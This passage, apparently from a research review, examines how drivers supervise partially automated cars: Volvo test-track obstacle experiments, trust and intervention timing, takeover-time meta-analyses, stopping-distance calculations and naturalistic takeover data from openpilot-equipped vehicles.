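| 3, hands-on not required | 30 | Half-hour lesson with videos of risky situations | To look ahead | 7 crashed (23%) |
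| 3, hands-on required | 30 | The same lesson | To look ahead and hold the wheel | 9 crashed (30%) |

Participants in the first experiment were told they had a "self-driving car" but were asked to supervise it, which is close to the mixed message some drivers get today. Eleven of the 30 looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at least once. One stared at the middle of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have crashed, because the car braked for them with 2 seconds left.

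Drivers paid much more attention in the later experiments. No driver in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers in the second and third experiments had their eyes on the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first. The researchers had improved the instructions and added the reminders at the same time, so either change could have helped.

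Looking ahead more did not prevent every crash, but attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38 percent of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash. Tivesten and colleagues later analysed the same drives and found that 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road over the whole half hour. A driver who sees the obstacle in the final seconds may still know less about what is happening than one who has been watching all along.

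### What the drivers expected

After the obstacle, drivers rated how much they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average rating was 6.2 among those who crashed and 3.8 among those who avoided it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, divided the same 76 people by their ratings. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed. So the obstacle was avoidable, although the experiments had no manual-driving group to show how many people would normally avoid it.

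Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said they had expected the car to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Another had trusted the car because it had made no errors up to then. Drivers in the third experiment had this expectation even though their lesson had specifically covered objects on the road that the car would not detect. Some had taken the lesson up to two weeks earlier, whereas the half hour of smooth driving was fresh in their minds.

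Seeing the car make one error did not reliably make drivers wary. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane about 15 minutes before it reached the garbage bag. Six of the 16 drivers did not intervene, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Those six may even have concluded that the car corrects its own mistakes.

The ratings should be treated with some caution because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag without touching the wheel may say "I trusted the car" because it is the easiest explanation. Some drivers also said that hitting the target in a controlled test probably wouldn't have been dangerous, and two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people do. The 28 percent is therefore a poor forecast for real roads. Even for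 this test, a sample of 76 is consistent with a true rate of about 19 to 39 percent.

In a newer experiment, *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car in a town. The drivers had good reason to expect failures, because each had practised on one silent failure before meeting six more, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. In about 15 percent of the events that the researchers analysed, the driver did not take over at all.

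These drivers knew that the car could fail silently, so misplaced trust is less likely to explain their misses. Drivers who reported better awareness of the situation were more likely to take over, while darkness and hidden hazards made a successful takeover less likely. Drivers reported their awareness after each event, so the outcome may have affected their answers. Still, some of the misses probably happened because drivers did not see or understand the hazard in time, and trusting the automation less would not prevent that.

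### Whether hands on the wheel help

Pipkorn and colleagues went through the Volvo videos frame by frame and noted when each driver first looked surprised, took hold of the wheel, steered or braked. In the third experiment, drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel began steering a median of 1.3 seconds before the obstacle, compared with 1.6 seconds for those who didn't have to. The difference could easily be chance, and there was no sign that holding the wheel led drivers to steer earlier.

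The crash figures alone can't rule out a benefit from the requirement. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with it and seven of 30 without it. With groups this small, those results are consistent with the requirement cutting the crash rate by about 15 percentage points or raising it by nearly 30.

Drivers' trust in the car was more closely related to when they acted.

| Median time before reaching the obstacle | Low trust | High trust |
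|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Taking hold of the wheel, if not already holding it | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Starting to steer | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

Low-trust and high-trust drivers noticed something unusual at about the same time, more than 7 seconds before the obstacle. The low-trust drivers then acted sooner, steering 0.8 seconds earlier. A car at 70 km/h travels about 16 metres in that time. About a third of the drivers who crashed never took hold of the wheel, roughly half never steered, and none braked.

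Trust alone does not explain who crashed, because 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. They tended to look surprised earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was not statistically significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

In the second experiment, where nobody had to hold the wheel, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last 5 seconds, and none of the five who crashed did. The drivers who took hold of it probably did so because they had already concluded that they needed to act. The result therefore doesn't show that a hands-on rule would help, because drivers can follow such a rule without changing what they expect the car to do.

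Hands on the wheel may matter more when the car itself steers wrongly. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment with 32 people in which the lane centring reached its limit in a bend. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to get their hands to the wheel, and none stayed in the lane. Pipkorn and colleagues cite research by Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in which more drivers dealt successfully with a lane drift that came without warning when the car made them hold the wheel after they ignored reminders to look ahead.

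In *Vehicle Automation Emergency Scenario*, Loeb, Vo-Phamhi and colleagues (2021) tested 60 teenagers, adults and older people in a simulated Level 2 car. On a two-way curved road, the car issued a takeover request 2.2 seconds before a collision. Only 12 percent of drivers had their hands on the wheel at that moment, and 64 percent had a foot near the pedals. All the drivers who reacted within 0.65 seconds avoided the crash, and all those who took longer than 0.9 seconds crashed.

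*Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, an article by the simulator company FAAC, reports that the car was travelling at about 30 mph (48 km/h) when it steered into oncoming traffic. According to the article, the researchers had explained the system's limits immediately before the drive and told participants that they were responsible for avoiding crashes, but 53 percent still crashed. Among participants aged 65 and over, 44 percent did not react at all.

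Drivers crashed despite the explicit warnings, but the warnings may have prevented other crashes, since the experiment had no group without them. According to FAAC, a driver normally takes 0.75 to 1 second to react, so even a fairly alert driver could have been too slow. Drivers were also told to take over. The result is therefore better evidence that they were physically unready than that they expected the car to cope.

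More time does not help a driver who never reacts. *Age and gender differences in emergency takeover from automated to manual driving* reports a companion simulator experiment in which the car headed for a closed motorway exit and drivers had 6.2 seconds to prevent a crash. Everyone who reacted within 4 seconds prevented it, but 40 percent of the drivers crashed, and 21 percent did not react at all.

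### An illustration: how sure must the driver be?

Suppose a driver sees a stopped car ahead and isn't certain that the automation will brake. Let p be the driver's estimate of the chance that it won't. L is the loss if it doesn't brake and the driver hasn't stepped in, and C is the loss from stepping in needlessly, such as a jolt or an annoyed driver behind.

Waiting costs pL on average, and stepping in costs (1 − p)C. Stepping in is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

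p > C / (C + L)

All the numbers that follow are invented. If the harm from an unnecessary override (C) is 1 and the harm from failing to step in when the car fails (L) is 1,000, a driver should step in once the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. A driver who believes there is a 1 percent chance of failure should therefore step in at once, even though 99 of every 100 such overrides will be unnecessary.

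A driver who trusts the car more starts below the threshold for stepping in and needs evidence to reach it. By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds of failure by how many times more likely that evidence is if the car is failing than if it is working. To reach a threshold of about 1 in 1,000, a driver who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence about 10 times more likely under failure, while one who starts at 1 in 100,000 needs evidence about 100 times more likely.

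The driver's main evidence that the car is failing is that it hasn't braked yet, but this evidence is weak at first because a working car wouldn't have braked yet either. Suppose a failing car never brakes, while a working car still hasn't braked in 10 percent of cases when 3 seconds remain, 1 percent when 2 seconds remain, and 0.1 percent when 1 second remains.

| Believed chance of failure | Evidence needed | Time left when the driver has it | Distance left at 70 km/h |
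|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | Can act at once | All of it |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 10 times likelier under failure | 3 s | 58 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 100 times | 2 s | 39 m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1,000 times | 1 s | 19 m |

Hard braking from 70 km/h takes about 24 metres. If the driver also needs a second to get a foot on the brake, the car travels another 19 metres, and only the drivers in the first two rows can stop in time. The others can at best swerve, though they too reasoned sensibly from what they believed at the start.

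Drivers may step in later if they are told that the car drives better than a person. If this claim made a driver think failure was ten times less likely, the driver would need ten times as much evidence before stepping in and, with these numbers, would wait another second. It is unknown whether such claims change beliefs about a particular hazard, and the experiments on how instructors describe a system had mixed results for response times.

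Drivers can also start with the wrong estimate of how likely the car is to fail. A car that makes one error in 10,000 miles may still fail every time it meets one particular rare hazard, such as a stationary vehicle in its path when it is travelling at high speed. The driver needs to judge the chance of failure at that hazard, but half an hour of smooth driving is mostly evidence of how the car handles ordinary conditions.

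### Measuring the cost of waiting

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues measured this kind of delay in a simulator in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2019). Some people drove with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a speed, and others with adaptive cruise control, which failed without warning. When the car ahead slowed down, the people with adaptive cruise control braked significantly later.

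The researchers explain this with looming, the rate at which an object's image grows relative to its size. For an object straight ahead, looming is roughly 1 divided by the time to collision. In their model, the driver adds up evidence from zero and brakes when the total reaches 1. Without random variation, the total grows at this rate:

k × (looming seen − looming expected)

The researchers set the constant k at 2.7 by fitting it to five earlier experiments. A driver using ordinary cruise control expects no looming, so any looming counts as evidence. A driver who expects the car to brake expects some looming as the car closes in, so only looming beyond that amount counts.

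If an obstacle appears 3 seconds ahead, the formula predicts that a driver who expects no help from the car will brake after 0.9 seconds, with 2.1 seconds left. It predicts that a driver who expects the car to slow steadily and stop just short of the obstacle will brake 1.2 seconds later, with 0.9 seconds left.

That is longer than the 0.8-second gap in steering between Volvo's high-trust and low-trust drivers, and close to the roughly 1-second delay that Lee and colleagues measured for two of their hazards. The agreement is only rough. The Volvo drivers mostly steered rather than braked, and Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues initially predicted slower responses than those of real drivers.

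Another possible explanation is that supervising lowers arousal, so people take in evidence more slowly. A model based on this idea and one based on drivers' expectations both fitted the data well. The expectation-based model has the advantage that it could predict the average delay without changing the constants for manual driving, but the experiment doesn't rule out that drivers were simply less alert.

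### Where the threshold model is too simple

Drivers don't calculate probabilities. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which drivers under time pressure settle for a response that seems good enough and give rare events too little weight. Underweighting a rare failure would make drivers step in even later than the threshold implies. But people also react strongly to fast-approaching objects, which would make them step in sooner. The threshold can't show which effect is stronger.

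This explanation also assumes that the driver is wondering whether the car will fail. Of the 16 people who crashed in Volvo's third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene, so some drivers may never have weighed the two options. By contrast, several participants in Russell and colleagues' track experiment wanted to see what the car would do, which sounds much more like a choice to wait for evidence.

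The losses vary too. A driver who thinks that hitting a garbage bag would be only 10 times as bad as a needless override has a threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If that driver starts by putting the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, reaching the threshold takes evidence about 1,000 times more likely if the automation has failed than if it hasn't. For the Volvo participants who thought a collision would be harmless, waiting was more reasonable than the crash count suggests. On a busy road, a sudden swerve can itself cause a crash, so C may be much higher than 1.

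A driver can also prepare to take over without yet doing so, by holding the wheel or moving a foot to the brake. This has almost no downside and shortens the response if the car does fail. Even a driver who is 99.99 percent sure that the car will brake has good reason to prepare, so it takes much less doubt to justify preparing than to justify overriding the car.

Finally, a driver may decide to override the system but be unable to do it. In the second part of the 32-person simulator experiment, the emergency braking system braked for no reason. Twenty-five people failed to override it with the accelerator, although the researchers had given half of the participants the same information as a real car's manual. Once a driver does brake or steer, the outcome also depends on other skills.

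### Drivers who step in early

Many Tesla users have described the opposite habit. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of Full Self-Driving, about when and why they or the car switched the automation off. The table gives some of the reasons.

| Reason for switching off | Mentions |
|---|---|
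| Turns, apart from unprotected left turns | 186 |
| Objects and events, such as potholes, roadworks and emergency vehicles | 149 |
| Expecting the car to fail | 138 |
| Heavy or complex traffic | 80 |
| Bad weather | 75 |
| Uncomfortable passengers | 28 |
| Sudden, harsh braking | 25 |
| Frustration or stress | 17 |
| Enjoying manual driving | 17 |

Nordhoff counted mentions of each reason with a keyword search, so one person could be counted several times. The figures don't show how many drivers gave each reason or how often it arose on the road. The counts for weather and objects also include times when the automation switched itself off.

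The drivers who expected a failure often took over before the car began the manoeuvre. They felt unsafe or distrusted the system, and thought they could handle the situation better themselves. The threshold predicts this for drivers who have seen the car make mistakes, because someone who thinks it will mishandle one turn in 20 has no reason to wait for proof.

Drivers also switched the automation off for reasons that had little to do with a crash. Some did so because a passenger was uneasy, and others because they didn't want to confuse or anger other road users. Unlike in the illustration, waiting in a real car can mean several unpleasant seconds for everyone in it, even if the car turns out to be working. Overriding early can therefore be sensible even when the driver is fairly sure that nothing will go wrong.

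Early overrides do not necessarily show that a driver supervises well in general. The same person might take over at every roundabout, having seen the car struggle there, but wait too long on a motorway where it has never failed. Interviews are unlikely to reveal that delay, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. Nordhoff's participants were mostly enthusiasts from Tesla's online communities, and 91 percent were men. The software they described has since improved, so drivers now probably see fewer mistakes that would teach them to step in early.

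Evidence from ordinary driving is more reassuring than evidence from the test track. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent instrumented cars to 120 people for four weeks each. The drivers covered 70,384 miles with automated steering and speed control both active. Their behaviour was consistent with active supervision, and they responded to takeover requests. Over all 216,585 miles, automated and manual, the researchers recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. They found no statistical link between the rate of these events and whether the automation was on.

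This doesn't contradict the Volvo experiments, which created a rare failure on purpose. If a car ignored an obstacle in its lane once every 100,000 miles, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the 120 drivers saw it happen.

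## What happens in the seconds of a takeover

A driver who decides to step in has to go through several steps, over a few seconds, to get control of the car. Researchers disagree about which step completes the takeover. This matters because a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still be about to hit something.

### From looking up to driving steadily

*Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) divides the driver's part of a takeover into four stages. The driver looks back at the road, works out what is going on and what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and carries out the action. The table splits the second of these stages into understanding and choosing, and adds the car's own part and the settling down afterwards.

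| Stage | What has to happen | What researchers can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes return | The driver looks at the road | Direction of gaze |
| Scene understood | The driver finds the hazard and the free space around it | Very little directly; mirror checks are a hint |
| Action chosen | The driver settles on braking, steering or both | Whether the choice was right |
| Hands and feet move | The driver reaches the wheel and pedals | Video, touch and pedal sensors |
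| System yields | The automation stops steering, controlling speed, or both | The car's own log |
| Manoeuvre stabilises | The danger passes and the car travels steadily again | Speed, lane position, time to collision |

These stages overlap. A driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong, and a Level 2 driver who is supervising properly already has their eyes on the road.

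The automation doesn't always switch off completely or at once when a driver intervenes. In the simulator that Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues used, drivers could switch it off by pressing a button on the steering wheel, pressing the brake pedal more than a quarter of the way, or steering sharply enough to move the car sideways faster than about 1 metre per second. A driver who steered more gently was still sharing the steering with the system. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) describes a Tesla Model S P90 with an early version of Autopilot. Braking switched off the whole system, but steering switched off only the lane centring, so after a swerve the adaptive cruise control still controlled the car's speed.

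### Why touching the wheel is not control

Takeover time usually means the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles on Level 3, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands back on the wheel. Others wait for a deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent, so they can record a different time for the same takeover.

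Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input. They cite research in which the time drivers took to become physically ready barely varied between situations, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. Drivers can grab the wheel in response to an alarm before they know what it is about.

In an experiment by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 25 people played a game on a mounted tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove at 110 km/h (68 mph) towards a much slower vehicle. The car issued a takeover request 12 seconds before it would have hit that vehicle. Other cars were coming up fast in the left lane, sometimes far enough back for the driver to pull out and sometimes so close that the driver had to brake. In some drives, graphics overlaid on the road showed whether the left lane was free or which action to take. The graphics did not significantly change how quickly people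 first reacted, but they helped more people make the right choice.

A driver who makes the right first input still has more to do. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* treats the takeover as lasting until the driver has dealt with the original problem and readjusted to manual driving. It describes a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to avoid a collision.

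Full recovery can take much longer than the first response. A conference paper by Schwarz cites older research on highly automated cars that found drivers needed about 15 seconds to take back control and sometimes as long as 40 seconds to drive steadily again. An attentive Level 2 driver should need less time because they have been following the traffic.

### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a long tail of slow times. The slowest group was given a takeover request with a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

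Each of the 520 values is a group average, so it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took. Times also tended to vary more in groups with longer averages. Zhang and colleagues warn that crash risk depends on the extremes, and that their analysis can't show how much time would be safe. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

Only 62 of the values came from Level 2, and they averaged 2.14 seconds. The other 458 came from Level 3 or above and averaged 2.80 seconds. Drivers at the higher levels often had another task and more time to respond, so the gap is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues excluded studies that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, so their Level 2 average comes from hands-free driving and is weak evidence about hands-on systems.

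Eriksson, Banks and Stanton summarise an earlier review that is more relevant to failures without warning. In that review, drivers without automation took about 1 second to respond to a sudden event in traffic. Drivers using assisted steering or adaptive cruise control took 1.1 to 1.5 seconds longer when the automation suddenly failed, or 2.1 to 2.5 seconds in all.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how drivers take over when nothing is wrong. Their 26 participants supervised a simulated car on a motorway or read a newspaper, and took over when the car asked them to. This took them between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Participants were slower when reading the newspaper, and their times varied more.

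The driver who took 25.7 seconds may not have needed that long, because there was no hazard ahead and the researchers had told participants to take over only when they felt it was safe. The result is more useful for planned handovers, such as leaving a motorway, where allowing only the average time would rush about half the drivers or more. Stanton argued that designers should allow for the full range of times.

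Eriksson, Banks and Stanton compared the simulator results with those of 12 people who drove the Model S on two English motorways. Both groups responded to the same kind of spoken and visual request.

| | Simulator | Tesla Model S on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 26 | 12 |
| Median takeover time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

People may take over faster on a real road than in a simulator, but some of the difference may come from the controls. The simulator drivers had to press a button on a central display, whereas the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers, who were on a motorway, had also had extra driver training and had a safety driver beside them. They took over about a dozen times in 20 minutes, so the later takeovers can hardly have surprised them.

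### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments, which allows conclusions about cause. The table gives the average change in takeover time.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
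| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A sound, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
| A vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for sound and vibration are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies.

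Holding a phone delays a driver's takeover far more than watching a film on a mounted screen. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which moving the arms back to the controls took longer than noticing and understanding the request. Tasks that only involved listening or thinking had no significant effect on takeover time in their overall model.

In a simulator study, *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) also found that a conversation or a memory task affected vehicle control less than the type of hazard did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres than a crash blocking the road, perhaps because a driver has to predict where a pedestrian will go. Neither result shows that conversation is harmless to supervision, since a driver thinking about something else may be slower to notice a hazard.

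Drivers generally take longer to take over when they have more time. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Drivers who aren't in a hurry can check their mirrors and adjust their seat first. A slow takeover in a relaxed test is therefore no sign of incompetence, and drivers may be quick in an emergency only because they have no choice.

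Because practice shortens takeover times, many published times are probably too short for a driver's first real failure. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many had already practised taking over, unlike a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year.

Sekadakis and Yannis (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 automation. Alerts were associated with 64.7 percent shorter takeover times, the same direction of effect that Zhang and colleagues found. But urgent requests were associated with 36.7 percent longer times, and heavier traffic with shorter ones, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. "Urgent" may refer to different things in the two reviews, such as the style of the alert in one and the closeness of the hazard in the other.

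Comparisons across experiments can also be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the average takeover time was longer in studies with a takeover request (2.75 seconds) than in studies without one (2.40 seconds), even though a request made people faster within the same experiment. The studies without requests tended to be about Level 2, where drivers were already supposed to be watching. Comparisons within the same experiment are therefore a better guide to the effect of an alert.

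A warning matters most when the driver is busy with something else. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a test-track experiment in which a safety driver in the passenger seat steered with a joystick while 49 participants believed the car was driving itself at Level 3. The participants read or answered emails, as Level 3 allows. When the car clearly told them to take over, they took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

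Later the car drifted slowly towards the oncoming lane without a warning, and nobody took over safely and in time. Six people were slightly late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 took over too late or did not react. Level 2 drivers should do better because their job is to watch the road, but a Level 2 driver who is reading emails is in much the same position.

Some takeover requests come too late to be useful. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes track tests in which two real cars issued a takeover request only about half a second before they left the lane. Even the fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' collection took longer than that on average.

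### Quick takeovers can be bad ones

Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and cornering, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. This probably doesn't mean that drivers would be safer if they waited, because emergencies both cause crashes and make people respond quickly. Still, a driver who reacts before understanding the scene can choose the wrong action, and Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which time pressure or mental workload led to fast but dangerous responses.

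No single measure shows how well a driver takes over. A driver can keep a large time to collision by braking violently, which scores well on that measure but is unpleasant for the passengers and may surprise the car behind. Researchers therefore need to look at braking, steering, lane position and the distance to other vehicles together.

Liang and colleagues also estimated how much time drivers need after their first deliberate input. For ten experiments, they subtracted the observed takeover time from the total time that the experimenters considered sufficient. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start acting, which left 6 seconds for sorting out the situation.

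These figures come mostly from Level 3 studies and include some allowance for comfort. A driver can survive with less time, and may have to if the system fails without warning.

### Stopping from 70 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. The automation doesn't slow the car, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to start braking, which is at the slow end of the average range for sudden failures. The brakes then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road.

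- Distance covered during the delay: 31.3 × 2.5 = 78 metres
- Distance covered while braking: 31.3² ÷ (2 × 8) = 61 metres

The car needs about 139 metres to stop. At a steady 70 mph it would cover that distance in about 4.5 seconds, so the driver must begin the takeover at least that long before the car would reach a hazard. The brakes must come on with about 2 seconds left.

The next table assumes that the driver has only 3 seconds, about as long as Volvo's drivers had after the car in front swerved away.

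| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle, starting 3 s away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 92 m | Stops just short of it |
| 1.5 s | 108 m | 34 mph (54 km/h) |
| 2 s | 124 m | 49 mph (79 km/h) |
| 2.5 s | 139 m | 60 mph (97 km/h) |

A driver who responds after 1 second avoids the crash, but one who responds after 1.5 seconds hits the obstacle at 34 mph. Even a late response reduces the damage by slowing the car before impact.

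The calculation assumes full braking from the first instant, which few drivers achieve. At half the braking force, the car needs about 201 metres and the driver needs 6.4 seconds. The distances are much shorter if the vehicle ahead is moving. At a steady 50 mph (80 km/h), for example, the driver behind has to lose only 20 mph, and a gap of about 27 metres is enough with the same 2.5-second delay. This difference is one reason stationary vehicles on fast roads are so dangerous for a driver who is slow to take over.

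Steering can take less room than braking. A car accelerating sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves 2 metres to the side in 1 second, which might be enough to miss a parked car. But the driver needs an empty lane to move into, and then has to straighten up while still doing 70 mph.

### Takeovers recorded on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines takeovers outside the laboratory. Its dataset, ADAS-TO, contains clips of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models, including the Tesla Model 3 and Ford Mustang Mach-E. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the automation switched off and the 10 seconds after.

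The recordings come from cars with openpilot, open-source driver assistance software. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. In the rest, openpilot drove. The dataset groups different model years and software versions under each model name, so it can't show whether newer systems produce better takeovers.

About 60 percent of takeovers were routine, involving a turn, a lane change, or a stop at something like a red light. Wang and Zhou removed these and some unclear cases, then analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another car. Sorting the clips took some judgement, and when the team labelled 325 clips a second time without seeing the original labels, the two sets agreed for 79 percent.

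#### Who acts first

In 65.6 percent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds. This order is unsurprising because pressing the brake often switches the system off, but it means that a researcher who starts timing when the automation switches off will miss the beginning of many takeovers.

Braking rises sharply around the switch to manual control and soon fades. Drivers keep steering actively for several seconds and press the accelerator more as time goes on, often to get back up to speed.

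#### Why the margin keeps shrinking

In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of them, the lowest time to collision in the next 5 seconds was below the lowest in the previous 5 seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its low point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. (This is the low point of a curve averaged over all the braking cases. Individual drivers may have reached theirs sooner or later.)

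These results sound alarming, but even a good takeover can produce them. While the car is closing on the one ahead, time to collision changes at this rate:

−1 + (gap × relative braking) ÷ (closing speed)²

"Relative braking" means how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. With no relative braking, time to collision falls by 1 second every second. It rises only when relative braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap.

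Suppose the car is 40 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. The driver takes over and brakes steadily at 2 metres per second squared, while the vehicle ahead keeps its speed. The car stops closing after 5 seconds, with 15 metres to spare. Time to collision still falls for the first 1.1 seconds, from 4 to about 3.9 seconds, because stopping the fall immediately would take braking of 2.5 metres per second squared. This takeover would therefore count among the 78.5 percent, even though the driver braked adequately.

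The study also doesn't show that taking over makes the situation more dangerous. Drivers often step in because the gap is closing, so takeovers and dangerous moments would occur together even if taking over had no effect on the danger. To find its effect, researchers would need to know what the car would have done if the driver had left it alone. It might have braked a moment later, or hit the vehicle ahead. Wang and Zhou say explicitly that they can't determine this from their data.

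Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within 5 seconds. They counted a conflict as over when the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead for at least a second, or when time to collision returned to its pre-takeover level for that long. In 772 of the 2,031 cases, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the data before the conflict had ended. The estimates assume that those cases would have turned out like the others, which may be wrong if the vehicle disappeared because the situation was unusual.

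#### A model of the driver's braking

Wang and Zhou also fitted a car-following model, an equation that predicts how a driver speeds up or slows down behind another vehicle. They used 822 takeovers in which the driver stayed behind the same vehicle for at least 5 seconds. For a car that is closing in, the fitted equation is:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Speed is in metres per second and the gap is in metres. Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap. The model applies a delay of about a third of a second. Doubling the looming doubles the braking, and drivers brake harder for the same looming at higher speeds. In the example above, with a 40-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the model predicts braking of 4.4 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and 2.6 at half that speed.

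When the researchers tested the model on drivers it had not been fitted to, its median error in predicting the gap over 5 seconds was 1.34 metres. A rival model did about as well, so the fit doesn't prove that drivers respond to looming.

They then used the equation to study what prompts people to take over. For each moment with the automation on, they calculated how a human driver would have driven during the previous second and compared that with what the car did. When the looming was greater than the equation predicted, the driver was more likely to take over. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter of a second were about 20 percent higher.

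This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car brakes later than they would. But the model describes people who had just taken over, often in a difficult situation, and may have braked harder than usual. The car could look slow to brake by comparison even when it was driving acceptably. The extra looming also improved predictions only slightly over simpler measures such as speed and closing speed.

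#### Who and what the recordings leave out

The drivers aren't representative of the public. Many recordings came from volunteers in the openpilot community, who probably know more about driver assistance than most owners. Most clips are from North America, and some drivers supplied far more clips than others.

There is also no video of the driver. The clips show when drivers pressed the brake, but not whether they had been watching the road or had looked up from a phone a second earlier. The study therefore couldn't measure the early stages of the takeover, including how long drivers took to notice a hazard.

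The biggest gap comes from how Wang and Zhou built their dataset, which includes a clip only if the automation switched off. A driver who watched the car head for an obstacle and never stepped in would not appear unless the system switched itself off. The recordings can therefore show how takeovers unfold, but not how often drivers fail to take over.

Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with unusually small margins, strong responses or erratic movement. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover in 40 percent of these cases, and the median peak braking was 3.3 metres per second squared, well below the 8 used in the stopping calculation. Many of these drivers only had to slow down rather than stop, because the vehicle ahead was still moving.

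In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded data. In such cases, a driver can see a hazard that the car may not be responding to. The mismatch doesn't prove that the automation had failed to detect the vehicle, because the manufacturers' systems don't reveal which vehicle they are following.

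## What crash investigations found

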